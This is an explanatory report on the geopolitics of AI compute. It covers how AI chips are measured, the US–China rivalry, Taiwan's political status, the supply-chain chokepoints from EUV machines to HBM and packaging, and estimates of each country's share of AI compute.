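# AI, compute and the global balance of power: US–China rivalry, Taiwan and chip fabrication

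## What compute is and why states compete for it

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The United States and China are far ahead of other countries in AI, and both governments treat the supply of compute as a matter of national strategy. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which launched a national network in 2022 to pool computing power across the country. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the best AI chips, and most of its plants are in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims as part of its territory. The competition over AI is therefore tied to an older dispute over Taiwan's sovereignty.

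### Training and inference

A modern AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, together with instructions for combining them with what a user types. Developers set these numbers by training the model. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The cycle then repeats. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), sometimes for more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, much of which can be done in parallel. AI chips carry out huge numbers of these operations at once, far faster than ordinary processors can.

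AI developers use compute for experiments as well as for the training run that produces the finished model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, covers OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The chips used for a well-known model's final training run are therefore a poor guide to what its developer needs to make the next one.

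Inference means running a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but every use requires compute, and a long task that the model works through on its own requires more than a single question. Training and inference can use the same chips, so a developer short of chips has to choose between improving its next model and serving the customers of its current one. A country short of chips could have an excellent model and still be unable to offer it to most of its firms, or to its army.

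Both activities use a lot of electricity. An AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The other server components, cabling and cooling need as much again, so a data centre with 100,000 such chips requires around 200 megawatts. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of all AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York State uses at its peak. Leading chips do roughly 40 per cent more work per watt each year, but total consumption keeps rising because companies install new chips faster than efficiency improves. Where the grid cannot supply enough power, expensive chips sit unused in warehouses.

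Epoch AI found that chips, and the computing time that companies rent on them, make up 54 to 62 per cent of spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists. The best chip from Nvidia, the American firm that designs most of the world's AI chips, cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the newer chip provided seventeen times as much computation per dollar. A buyer limited to old chips therefore pays more for the same work, and also needs more electricity to do it.

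### Comparing unlike chips

Because chips differ so much, counting them says little. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses any AI chip's rated performance as a multiple of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022 and was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, does the conversion like this:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak operations per second of the chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100)

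Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 on 8-bit numbers, a coarse format that is precise enough for most AI work. A data centre with 100,000 TPUv7s and 70,000 H100s would therefore have a capacity of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, although it holds only 170,000 chips.

Measuring compute in H100-equivalents makes it possible to compare how much power different chips need for the same rated performance. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia on its own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and the power of its computing equipment at 170 megawatts, or about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million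 H100-equivalents, or about 1,100 watts each. Huawei's site needs nearly twice the electricity for the same rated performance, and the true gap may be wider because its figure leaves out cooling.

The H100-equivalent measures rated performance, the peak speed given on a chip's specification sheet. Actual performance can fall well short, usually because memory supplies data too slowly and leaves the chip's arithmetic units idle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points out that Nvidia's B200 can move data between memory and processor almost twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C. This difference matters most when a model handles long documents or writes long answers. The links between chips also affect performance. Epoch AI built an index that accounts for both memory and these links, in research listed under November 2026 in its *AI chips*. It found that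 the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while rated compute had grown only 2.6-fold. Chip counts are themselves estimates, pieced together from company accounts and press reports, and most could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. A tenfold gap between two countries in H100-equivalents is therefore solid evidence of a real difference, but a 20 per cent gap is not.

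### The balance of power

In international relations, the balance of power is the distribution of military, economic and technological capability among states, and also a theory of how states react to that distribution. Kenneth Waltz set out the best-known version of the theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He reasoned that states must see to their own security because no higher authority protects them, so when one grows much stronger, the others have reason to arm or join forces against it. Because the theory holds that relative position matters, a bargain that enriches both sides can still alarm the one that gains less. Stephen Walt amended the theory in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), arguing that states respond to threats, which depend on distance, offensive weapons and apparent intentions as well as strength. This helps explain why Japan arms itself against China and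 not against the United States, which is stronger but an ally. Balance-of-power theory has a mixed record of predicting events. William Wohlforth and colleagues (2007) tested it on international systems before and beyond modern Europe and found that balancing often failed to stop one state from dominating the rest.

Compute is a potential source of national strength, much as steel output was a century ago. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that compute should be the principal measure of technological competition between the United States and China. In this account, US export controls target semiconductors in order to slow China's progress in AI. The stakes look enormous to planners who believe that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work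 at least as well as people) will dominate for a century. There is reason to watch compute even if that prediction is wrong.

Harithas argues that a country's total compute can mislead, because a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time) is trained on a single developer's cluster of chips. China could have far less compute overall and still keep pace by concentrating it in one laboratory. Harithas judged that China could already match the largest American training clusters, which then held about 100,000 chips. Since August 2024, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee now has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about fourteen times the capacity of Horinger. Harithas expected improvised clusters to serve China for a while, but industrial scale to matter more in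 the long run unless Chinese researchers found methods that need far less compute.

"Control of AI" can mean control of chips, of the plants that make them, or of the models trained on those chips. A state can have one kind of control without the others, and each gives it something different.

Chips provide capacity now, but the advantage fades. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release. A state with a large stock of chips and no assured source of new ones would fall behind within a few years. Fabrication plants determine that future supply, but hosting them does not make a state an AI power. Most of TSMC's output leaves Taiwan, and 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A trained model is a computer file, so a thief can copy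 it, or a developer can publish it as an open-weight model for anyone to download. Running it still requires chips.

The country that hosts a data centre, the company that uses it and the plants that make advanced chips can all be in different places. G42, an Emirati company, owns the site of Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI, an American company, is to use it, and the plants that can make the most advanced chips are mostly in Taiwan. Ownership and use are often separate within one country too, so "control" of compute can mean either. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, and Anthropic has taken over the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre that belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI. Most of these assets are also private property, and the US government can forbid a sale abroad far more easily than it can direct what an American company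 does with its chips at home.

### Taiwan's political status

Taiwan, whose government also calls it the Republic of China (ROC), has 23.3 million people and elects its own president and legislature. The Qing Empire ceded the island to Japan in 1895, and the ROC, which then governed mainland China, took it over when Japan lost the Second World War in 1945. In 1949 the Communist Party won the Chinese civil war and founded the People's Republic of China (PRC) on the mainland, and the ROC government retreated to Taiwan. The PRC claims Taiwan as part of China. Its leader, Xi Jinping, has promised to strive for "peaceful reunification" but refused to renounce force (US Congressional Research Service, *Taiwan*, 2026). Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, judges that the Communist Party has always seen Taiwan mainly as a question of sovereignty and of the party's own legitimacy. The PRC's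 claim long predates the island's chip industry. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te of the Democratic Progressive Party, maintains that Taiwan is a sovereign country. The main opposition party, the Kuomintang, favours engagement with Beijing and is open to eventual unification with a democratic mainland. Brookings sees no evidence that support for unification is growing among Taiwan's people, or that there is broad support for formal independence if it would bring war.

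The United States does not recognise Taiwan as a state, but it does not rule out fighting for it. In 1979 Washington moved its recognition from the ROC to the PRC and "acknowledged", without endorsing, the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. US policy takes no position on Taiwan's sovereignty and regards its final status as undetermined, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan* explains. The Taiwan Relations Act, also passed in 1979, provides for the sale of defensive arms and makes it US policy to keep the capacity to resist an attack on the island, but does not oblige the United States to use that capacity. Presidents have generally declined to say what they would do, a policy known as "strategic ambiguity". Its defenders hope that it discourages Beijing from attacking and Taipei from declaring independence. Critics think it has outlived its purpose, and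 Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* traces it to a time when Washington and Beijing were drawing closer. In May 2026 President Donald Trump unsettled many in Taiwan by calling a $14 billion arms package "a very good negotiating chip" with China and saying that he did not want to travel 9,500 miles to fight a war. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress in June that policy had not changed. Chinese state media reported that when Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence" (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026), which is a weaker statement than saying that it opposes independence.

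### From supply chain to the behaviour of states

The argument that chips affect war and peace rests on a chain of causes. Control of the supply chain determines who can obtain compute. Compute, along with skilled people, data and good methods, determines how capable a country's AI models are. Capable models add to national power once armies, companies and laboratories use them. Leaders who see power shifting then respond, whether by arming, bargaining, looking for allies or, in the worst case, going to war. The chain can break at any point. Smugglers move chips past export controls, and a clever method can make up for missing hardware. An army may buy an excellent model and never learn to use it well. Leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, and they may be wrong.

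## Which countries control each stage of making AI chips

No country makes AI chips entirely on its own. Nvidia's B300, which went on sale in 2025, is typical. Engineers in the United States designed it, TSMC fabricates its processor mostly in Taiwan with Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, South Korean companies supply most of its memory, and Taiwanese companies build it into servers. Several stages are chokepoints, meaning they have so few suppliers that those suppliers or their governments can deny the product to others.

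### From design to server rack

At the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips provided more than 66 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. The other large designers are Google, Amazon and AMD, all American, and China's Huawei, which accounted for about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025. A rich company can design its own AI chip in a few years, as Google and Amazon have done. Design software is harder to replace. Engineers use it to lay out billions of transistors and find errors before a plant spends months making the chip. By common industry estimates, three companies have about three-quarters of the market: the American firms Synopsys and Cadence, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but grew out of an American company. A competitor would need each plant's cooperation to model its newest process accurately, so catching up at the leading edge would probably take many years.

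Chip plants use light to print circuits on silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns need EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells the machines. In each machine, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, the hot tin gives off extreme ultraviolet light, and mirrors direct the light onto the wafer. The laser comes from Trumpf and the mirrors from Zeiss, both German companies, and ASML's subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source. Japanese companies dominate the supporting equipment, such as the machines that coat the wafers. ASML and its partners needed about twenty years to bring EUV from research to mass production. A newcomer would know that the method works, but finding or creating suppliers as good as Zeiss could easily take a decade.

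Japan's main strength is materials. Its companies make roughly nine-tenths of the world's advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating in which a chip's pattern is printed, and about half of all silicon wafers. The food company Ajinomoto makes nearly all of the insulating film in the base of high-end chips. A chip plant can often choose among several suppliers of a material, but they may all be Japanese. Switching suppliers takes months or years of testing, because a slight impurity can ruin a batch. A new producer would need several years to reach the same quality.

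The next stage is leading-edge fabrication of the processor, or "logic". TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. TSMC's share is smaller when older kinds of chip are included. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts it at 72.5 per cent of revenue among foundries, which fabricate chips that other firms design, compared with 5.9 per cent for Samsung and 5.4 per cent for China's SMIC.

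TSMC has competitors at the leading edge. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). (The number is now a label for a generation of technology and does not measure any part of the chip.) But neither company makes nearly as many chips for outside customers as TSMC does. A new plant takes two to four years to build, according to CNAS, and a company new to leading-edge production needs longer because it must also learn to make chips with few defects. Rapidus, which started in Japan in 2022 with government money and technology from IBM, set a 2027 target for mass production.

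The B300 also needs 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Only three companies supply HBM in quantity. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50 per cent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean. Micron is American but makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. Samsung's share was only 15 per cent a year earlier, so an established memory maker can gain market share quickly. A newcomer would need years to build plants and master the process. It would also face an industry in which repeated slumps have cut the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three main ones.

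TSMC then joins the processor and the memory in a step called advanced packaging. Its method, CoWoS, sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with far denser wiring than an ordinary circuit board can carry. Nearly every major AI chip uses CoWoS, although Intel offers a rival method. Packaging capacity can grow faster than fabrication capacity. Epoch AI uses estimates that TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk that the monthly figure will be 200,000 or more in 2027, and says the equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. An outsider would need longer, perhaps two or three years, to reach a standard similar to TSMC's.

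About eight weeks after packaging, the chip ships to a server maker. Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and other Taiwanese companies assemble most of the world's AI servers, at plants in Taiwan, Mexico, Southeast Asia and, increasingly, the United States. They mount the chips on boards and fit the boards into racks with power supplies, cooling and network cables. Many other manufacturers could do this work, and a new assembly line takes about a year to set up.

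### The shortages of 2026

CNAS concluded in May 2026 that chips had overtaken electricity as the tightest limit on new compute, and that processor wafers and memory were in shortest supply. The limit had moved several times before that. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then added capacity, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the main constraint. HBM now accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines.

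Processors were easier to get at first because AI chips come from the same production lines as chips for phones and personal computers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. A designer could therefore get more processors by outbidding a phone maker, but could get more HBM only by taking it from another AI company or waiting for new plants.

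By 2026 AI chip designers could no longer secure enough manufacturing capacity by outbidding phone makers. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025 and at 100 per cent or more from the end of that year, when the company began postponing maintenance to keep up with demand. Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin series, are made on the same lines. CNAS cites reports that TSMC refused requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which works with Google to develop Google's chips.

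The shortage dates from investment decisions made several years earlier. TSMC and the big memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although spending on AI was already rising. The memory companies were losing money at the time and had seen competitors go bankrupt after building too much capacity. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether the demand for AI was real. A gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so making more HBM leaves fewer wafers for ordinary memory. As memory makers moved production to HBM, some ordinary memory prices rose by more than 600 per cent in 2025, which made phones and computers more expensive.

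Reports differ on how scarce packaging capacity was. CNAS quoted an industry assessment that it was "tight but easing", but in July Wei described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, Chen (2026) found in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that packaging and both of TSMC's most advanced processes were still in short supply. TSMC may have had some reason to stress scarcity, since Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* suggests that it was considering charging more. But the later reports agree with one another, and packaging probably remained a real constraint alongside memory and logic. In October, Wei said that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

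Production has kept growing during the shortage. The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, and Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in a single quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. But companies still cannot buy as many chips as they want, so suppliers can choose which customers to supply. Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX have responded by starting their own chip plant project, Terafab. Wei said that TSMC might cooperate, but only if TSMC ran the plant.

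### How a central position becomes power

TSMC's hold over its customers is commercial. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how a government can turn such a position into a means of coercion. They observe that economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users join the hub that already has the most users, and the hub learns more from its extra business than its competitors can. Companies build these networks to save money, usually without strategic aims, but a state with authority over a hub can then use it against others.

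Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use its control of a network's hub. They call cutting an adversary off from the hub the "chokepoint effect", and using the hub to watch what others do the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could see everyone. Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. American and European banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system from one New York bank. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. The United States obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorist finance after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks.

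The theory applies only where there are few hubs and few ways around them. Oil, for example, has so many sellers that no single point controls the market. Farrell and Newman argue that to use a hub, a state needs physical or legal authority over it, as well as laws and agencies that let the state give it orders. The internet shows why those laws and agencies matter. Much of the world's traffic passed through American companies, and US intelligence agencies had the legal powers to collect it, but the government had no comparable power to make those companies cut other countries off.

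Most of the chip supply chain has few enough hubs for the theory to apply, though server assembly has more, like the oil market. The legal condition is also easier to meet than it was for the internet, because the main chipmaking countries have export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods to certain places. American authority extends furthest because, under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control over foreign-made goods produced with US technology, and almost every advanced chip plant uses American tools or software.

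Chip companies hold information that governments could use to monitor rivals, though this gets less attention than denying rivals chips. TSMC sees the designs and order volumes of nearly every important AI chip before it reaches the market. In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers, including TSMC and Samsung, about their stocks, orders and customers. The request was voluntary, but the commerce secretary warned that she could compel answers. TSMC replied without giving details of individual customers. A government that obtained such details could estimate a rival's compute months in advance.

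### Who could deny what to whom

| Stage | Governments with authority | Who would lose most |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | United States | Chip designers in every country, including China |
| EUV machines | Netherlands; United States, through American parts | Plants in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States |
| Materials | Japan | Plants in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States |
| Leading-edge logic | Taiwan; United States, through tools and software | American chip designers |
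| HBM | South Korea; United States, directly over Micron and through tools over the others | American chip designers |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan; United States, through tools | American chip designers |
| Server assembly | Taiwan, Mexico and others | Data centre owners, for a short time |

China is missing from the last column for EUV machines because the Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell it one. China has already lost access to HBM, because new American restrictions closed the market in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month alone. The United States owned none of the plants, but it was able to deny China a product that South Korean companies made. Chinese buyers had expected the restrictions. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers other than the four big American designers took about 38 per cent of the world's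 HBM, which Epoch AI links to reports of Chinese stockpiling.

A supplier that stops selling to a customer normally loses the sale, but because capacity was scarce in 2026, it could sell that capacity to someone else. When uncertainty over the rules held up sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in March, Nvidia used its capacity at TSMC to make Rubin chips for American buyers instead. A shortage also makes it harder for the customer to find another supplier with spare capacity.

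Smaller powers have also used chokepoints, with modest results. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. Japan kept granting some licences, Korean companies found other sources, including a Japanese-backed plant in Belgium, and the big memory makers kept producing. In September 2025, Taiwan announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa after its government moved to downgrade Taiwan's representative office there. Taiwan suspended the restrictions within days, when South Africa asked for talks.

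The United States relies on other countries' companies for much of its position in AI chips, so its allies have power over it too. The Netherlands could refuse to let ASML supply or service machines at American plants. South Korea's two producers have more than four-fifths of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Micron could not replace them for years. A Taiwanese ban would stop most production of Nvidia's, Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips. Each government has the necessary legal powers. In the European Union, member states decide on export licences, so the Dutch government would make the decision on ASML.

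A country that used that power would do itself serious harm. The four American designers bought nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, so a South Korean ban would leave SK Hynix and Samsung with almost nobody to sell it to. ASML cannot build an EUV machine without the light source from San Diego. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also look to the United States for military support. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, two scholars of interdependence, argued that global networks have many hubs and tend to make countries dependent on one another, which makes coercion less attractive. This older view, which Farrell and Newman set out to challenge, describes relations between Washington and its chipmaking partners fairly well, but it fits relations with China less well because China is a large customer that controls none of the stages in the table.

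Allies are more likely to use their position to bargain, or to refuse to join American restrictions, than to cut the United States off. The United States needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation to widen its controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, and got it only after long negotiations. Farrell and Newman expected the greatest danger to American power over such networks to come from allies who decided that the United States was abusing that power, because allies control important hubs or could build alternatives.

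Cutting off supply also gives the target a reason to find a replacement. Farrell and Newman point to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that the United States cut off from American suppliers in 2018. The ban appears to have pushed Beijing to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips and put more effort into making its own. A chokepoint therefore remains useful only for about as long as it takes to build a replacement, which is perhaps a year for server assembly, several years for HBM or leading-edge logic, and a decade or so for EUV machines.

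## How much AI compute each country has

No government publishes a detailed count of the AI chips on its territory, so researchers estimate national totals from customs records, company accounts and satellite images. They agree that the United States has several times as much AI compute as China. Their estimates of China's share range from about 5 to 14 per cent of the world total, mainly because some researchers count the chips located in a country, some count the chips its companies own, and some count the chips its companies can use.

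### Location, ownership and use

Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, so customs records show fairly well where they go next. Epoch AI combined these records with estimates of China's own production to reach its figure of 72 per cent for the United States since 2022. In October 2026 it put China's share at about 10 per cent. The American share is rising and reached 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site Yam News. China had about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many were weaker models, partly because of export controls.

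China's share is about half as large when measured by chip ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. The researchers estimated ownership by dividing chip sales among the buyers. Nvidia, for example, has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to work out how much each one buys. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, computing time that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei.

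ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tried to count everything that Chinese companies could use. It arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, when the world total was about 20 million:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Running total as a share of the world's |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 2% |
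| Huawei's chips | 700,000 | 6% |
| Other Chinese designers' chips | 200,000 | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | 9% |
| Compute rented abroad | 1,030,000 | 14% |

Legal purchases and Huawei's chips together come to about 6 per cent, close to Epoch AI's ownership figure. All the chips inside China come to 9 per cent, close to the import figure, although the import figure also covers the first half of 2026. Rented compute accounts for the rest. These figures match partly because ChinaTalk took its Nvidia and Huawei numbers from Epoch AI. But a colleague, working separately, estimated how much compute China's models need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The estimate for rented compute is the least certain, ranging from 600,000 to 1.8 million.

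In a comment under the article, a reader cites an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If the figure is for 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. If it is for 8-bit operations, it equals only half that.

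The location, ownership and use of AI chips matter for different kinds of power. A government can inspect, tax, seize or disconnect a data centre on its own territory. The owner decides who can rent the chips, though its home government may be able to overrule it. The user gets the trained models and the work they do. In Johor, Malaysia, the American company Oracle provides a large cluster for ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Those chips would appear as Malaysian in customs data and as American in ownership data, while ChinaTalk counts them as available to China. ByteDance can train models on them now, but the American or Malaysian government could cut off its access, so China could not rely on them in a war.

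American data centres also help Chinese developers reach customers. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services helps Chinese models spread. An American company can own the chips and earn rent from them while they run a Chinese model.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) points out that the location of a company's headquarters or plants does not prove that a government controls the company or its plants. Similarly, Epoch AI's "China" category covers all companies based in mainland China, so the chips it counts are not necessarily owned by the Chinese state.

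### Concentration in a few American companies

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The similarity to the 72 per cent located in the United States is a coincidence, since these companies have data centres abroad and other American companies own chips too. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese companies.

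The companies that develop frontier models have much less compute than these totals suggest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. It estimates that the five developers with the most compute, all American, together probably used less than half. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

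National totals can therefore mislead, as Harithas warned. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the overall American lead at about seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine to one. But Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory's advantage over a Chinese counterpart is only about 3.5 to one. If the Chinese government pooled every AI chip in the country, it would have slightly more compute than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Pooling them would be difficult because the chips are of many kinds, are spread across many sites and are already in use.

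### Growth of the world total

The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, which is growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI found faster growth in 2023, about sixfold, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Emberson's earlier estimate, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, was higher, at 3.3-fold a year, partly because it went back to 2022 and so included that rush. The world's total stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025.

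When the total grows this fast, a constant percentage share hides a widening gap. Suppose that the world had 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, that this stock grows 2.5-fold a year, and that the United States keeps 72 per cent of it and China 10 per cent:

| End of year | World (millions) | United States (millions) | China (millions) | Gap (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 14.4 | 2.0 | 12.4 |
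| 2026 | 50 | 36.0 | 5.0 | 31.0 |
| 2027 | 125 | 90.0 | 12.5 | 77.5 |

The United States has 7.2 times as much compute as China throughout, but the absolute gap grows more than sixfold in two years. China's total in 2027 is nearly as large as the American total in 2025, so China stays a little over two years behind.

The most relevant of these numbers depends on what the compute is for. If a task needs a fixed amount of compute, such as training a model that can find a certain kind of software flaw, China can do it about two years after the United States. If the two countries' AI systems compete directly, for example when one side attacks computer networks that the other defends, the ratio matters more. The absolute gap matters most when every extra chip adds something, such as when running AI agents throughout an economy.

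### Horinger and Colossus 2

Because Chinese companies disclose little about their data centres, Epoch AI used satellite images to study Huawei's site at Horinger. Analysts looked for cooling towers, backup generators, water vapour and parked cars. Some satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan on a cooling tower leaves coloured streaks in the image, a sign that the data centre is running. The analysts then estimated the site's computing capacity from its cooling equipment, company statements and the types of chip available to Huawei.

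Horinger grew from about 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024 was Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger is two years behind the record.

Horinger may fall further behind. Epoch AI projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the computing capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, that site will have nearly 5 million by then, and Horinger will have about 3 per cent as much. A single site is weak evidence about a whole country, and China may have larger ones that outsiders have not found. But a cluster this size helps to show what Huawei can build with its own chips. National totals do not show this because they combine Chinese and foreign chips.

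### Europe, the Gulf and other regions

If the United States has 72 per cent of the world's AI compute and China has 10 per cent, the rest of the world has about 18 per cent. *Compute Forecast*, part of Europe 2031, a project that imagines how AI could affect Europe, estimates Europe's share at roughly 5 per cent, down from the 6 to 7 per cent that analysts reported for early 2025. Most European AI compute is in the Nordic countries. The forecast uses a list of existing and announced data centres to project that Europe's share will rise to 8 per cent in 2028 and fall back to just over 5 per cent in 2031, even though its capacity would grow about tenfold between the end of 2026 and 2031.

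The Gulf states have announced large projects, but there is no equally reliable estimate of the compute they have today. The United Arab Emirates plans 5 gigawatts of AI data centres and Saudi Arabia 3.5 gigawatts. India has announced about 5 gigawatts and South Korea about 4. For comparison, the whole world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Projects of this size are often delayed or scaled back, and most will also need chips from American designers.

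Europe 2031 projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11 per cent of the world's AI compute by the end of the decade, and the United States a little under 70 per cent. The United States has recently been taking a larger share of new compute than before, so the import data do not yet show such a shift.

### What the counts miss

Sales figures include chips that are not yet in use and chips that have since burned out. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. Installed chips may also be idle for much of the day, and few companies disclose how heavily they use their chips.

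Software makes some chips less useful than their specifications suggest. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's chips, using its CUDA software. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. A national total that includes many Huawei chips therefore probably overstates how much computing China can do in practice.

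The H100-equivalent can also understate China's capacity. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. ChinaTalk counts these as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But the H20 has fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at inference. China's share of the world's capacity to run models may therefore be larger than its share of compute measured in H100-equivalents.

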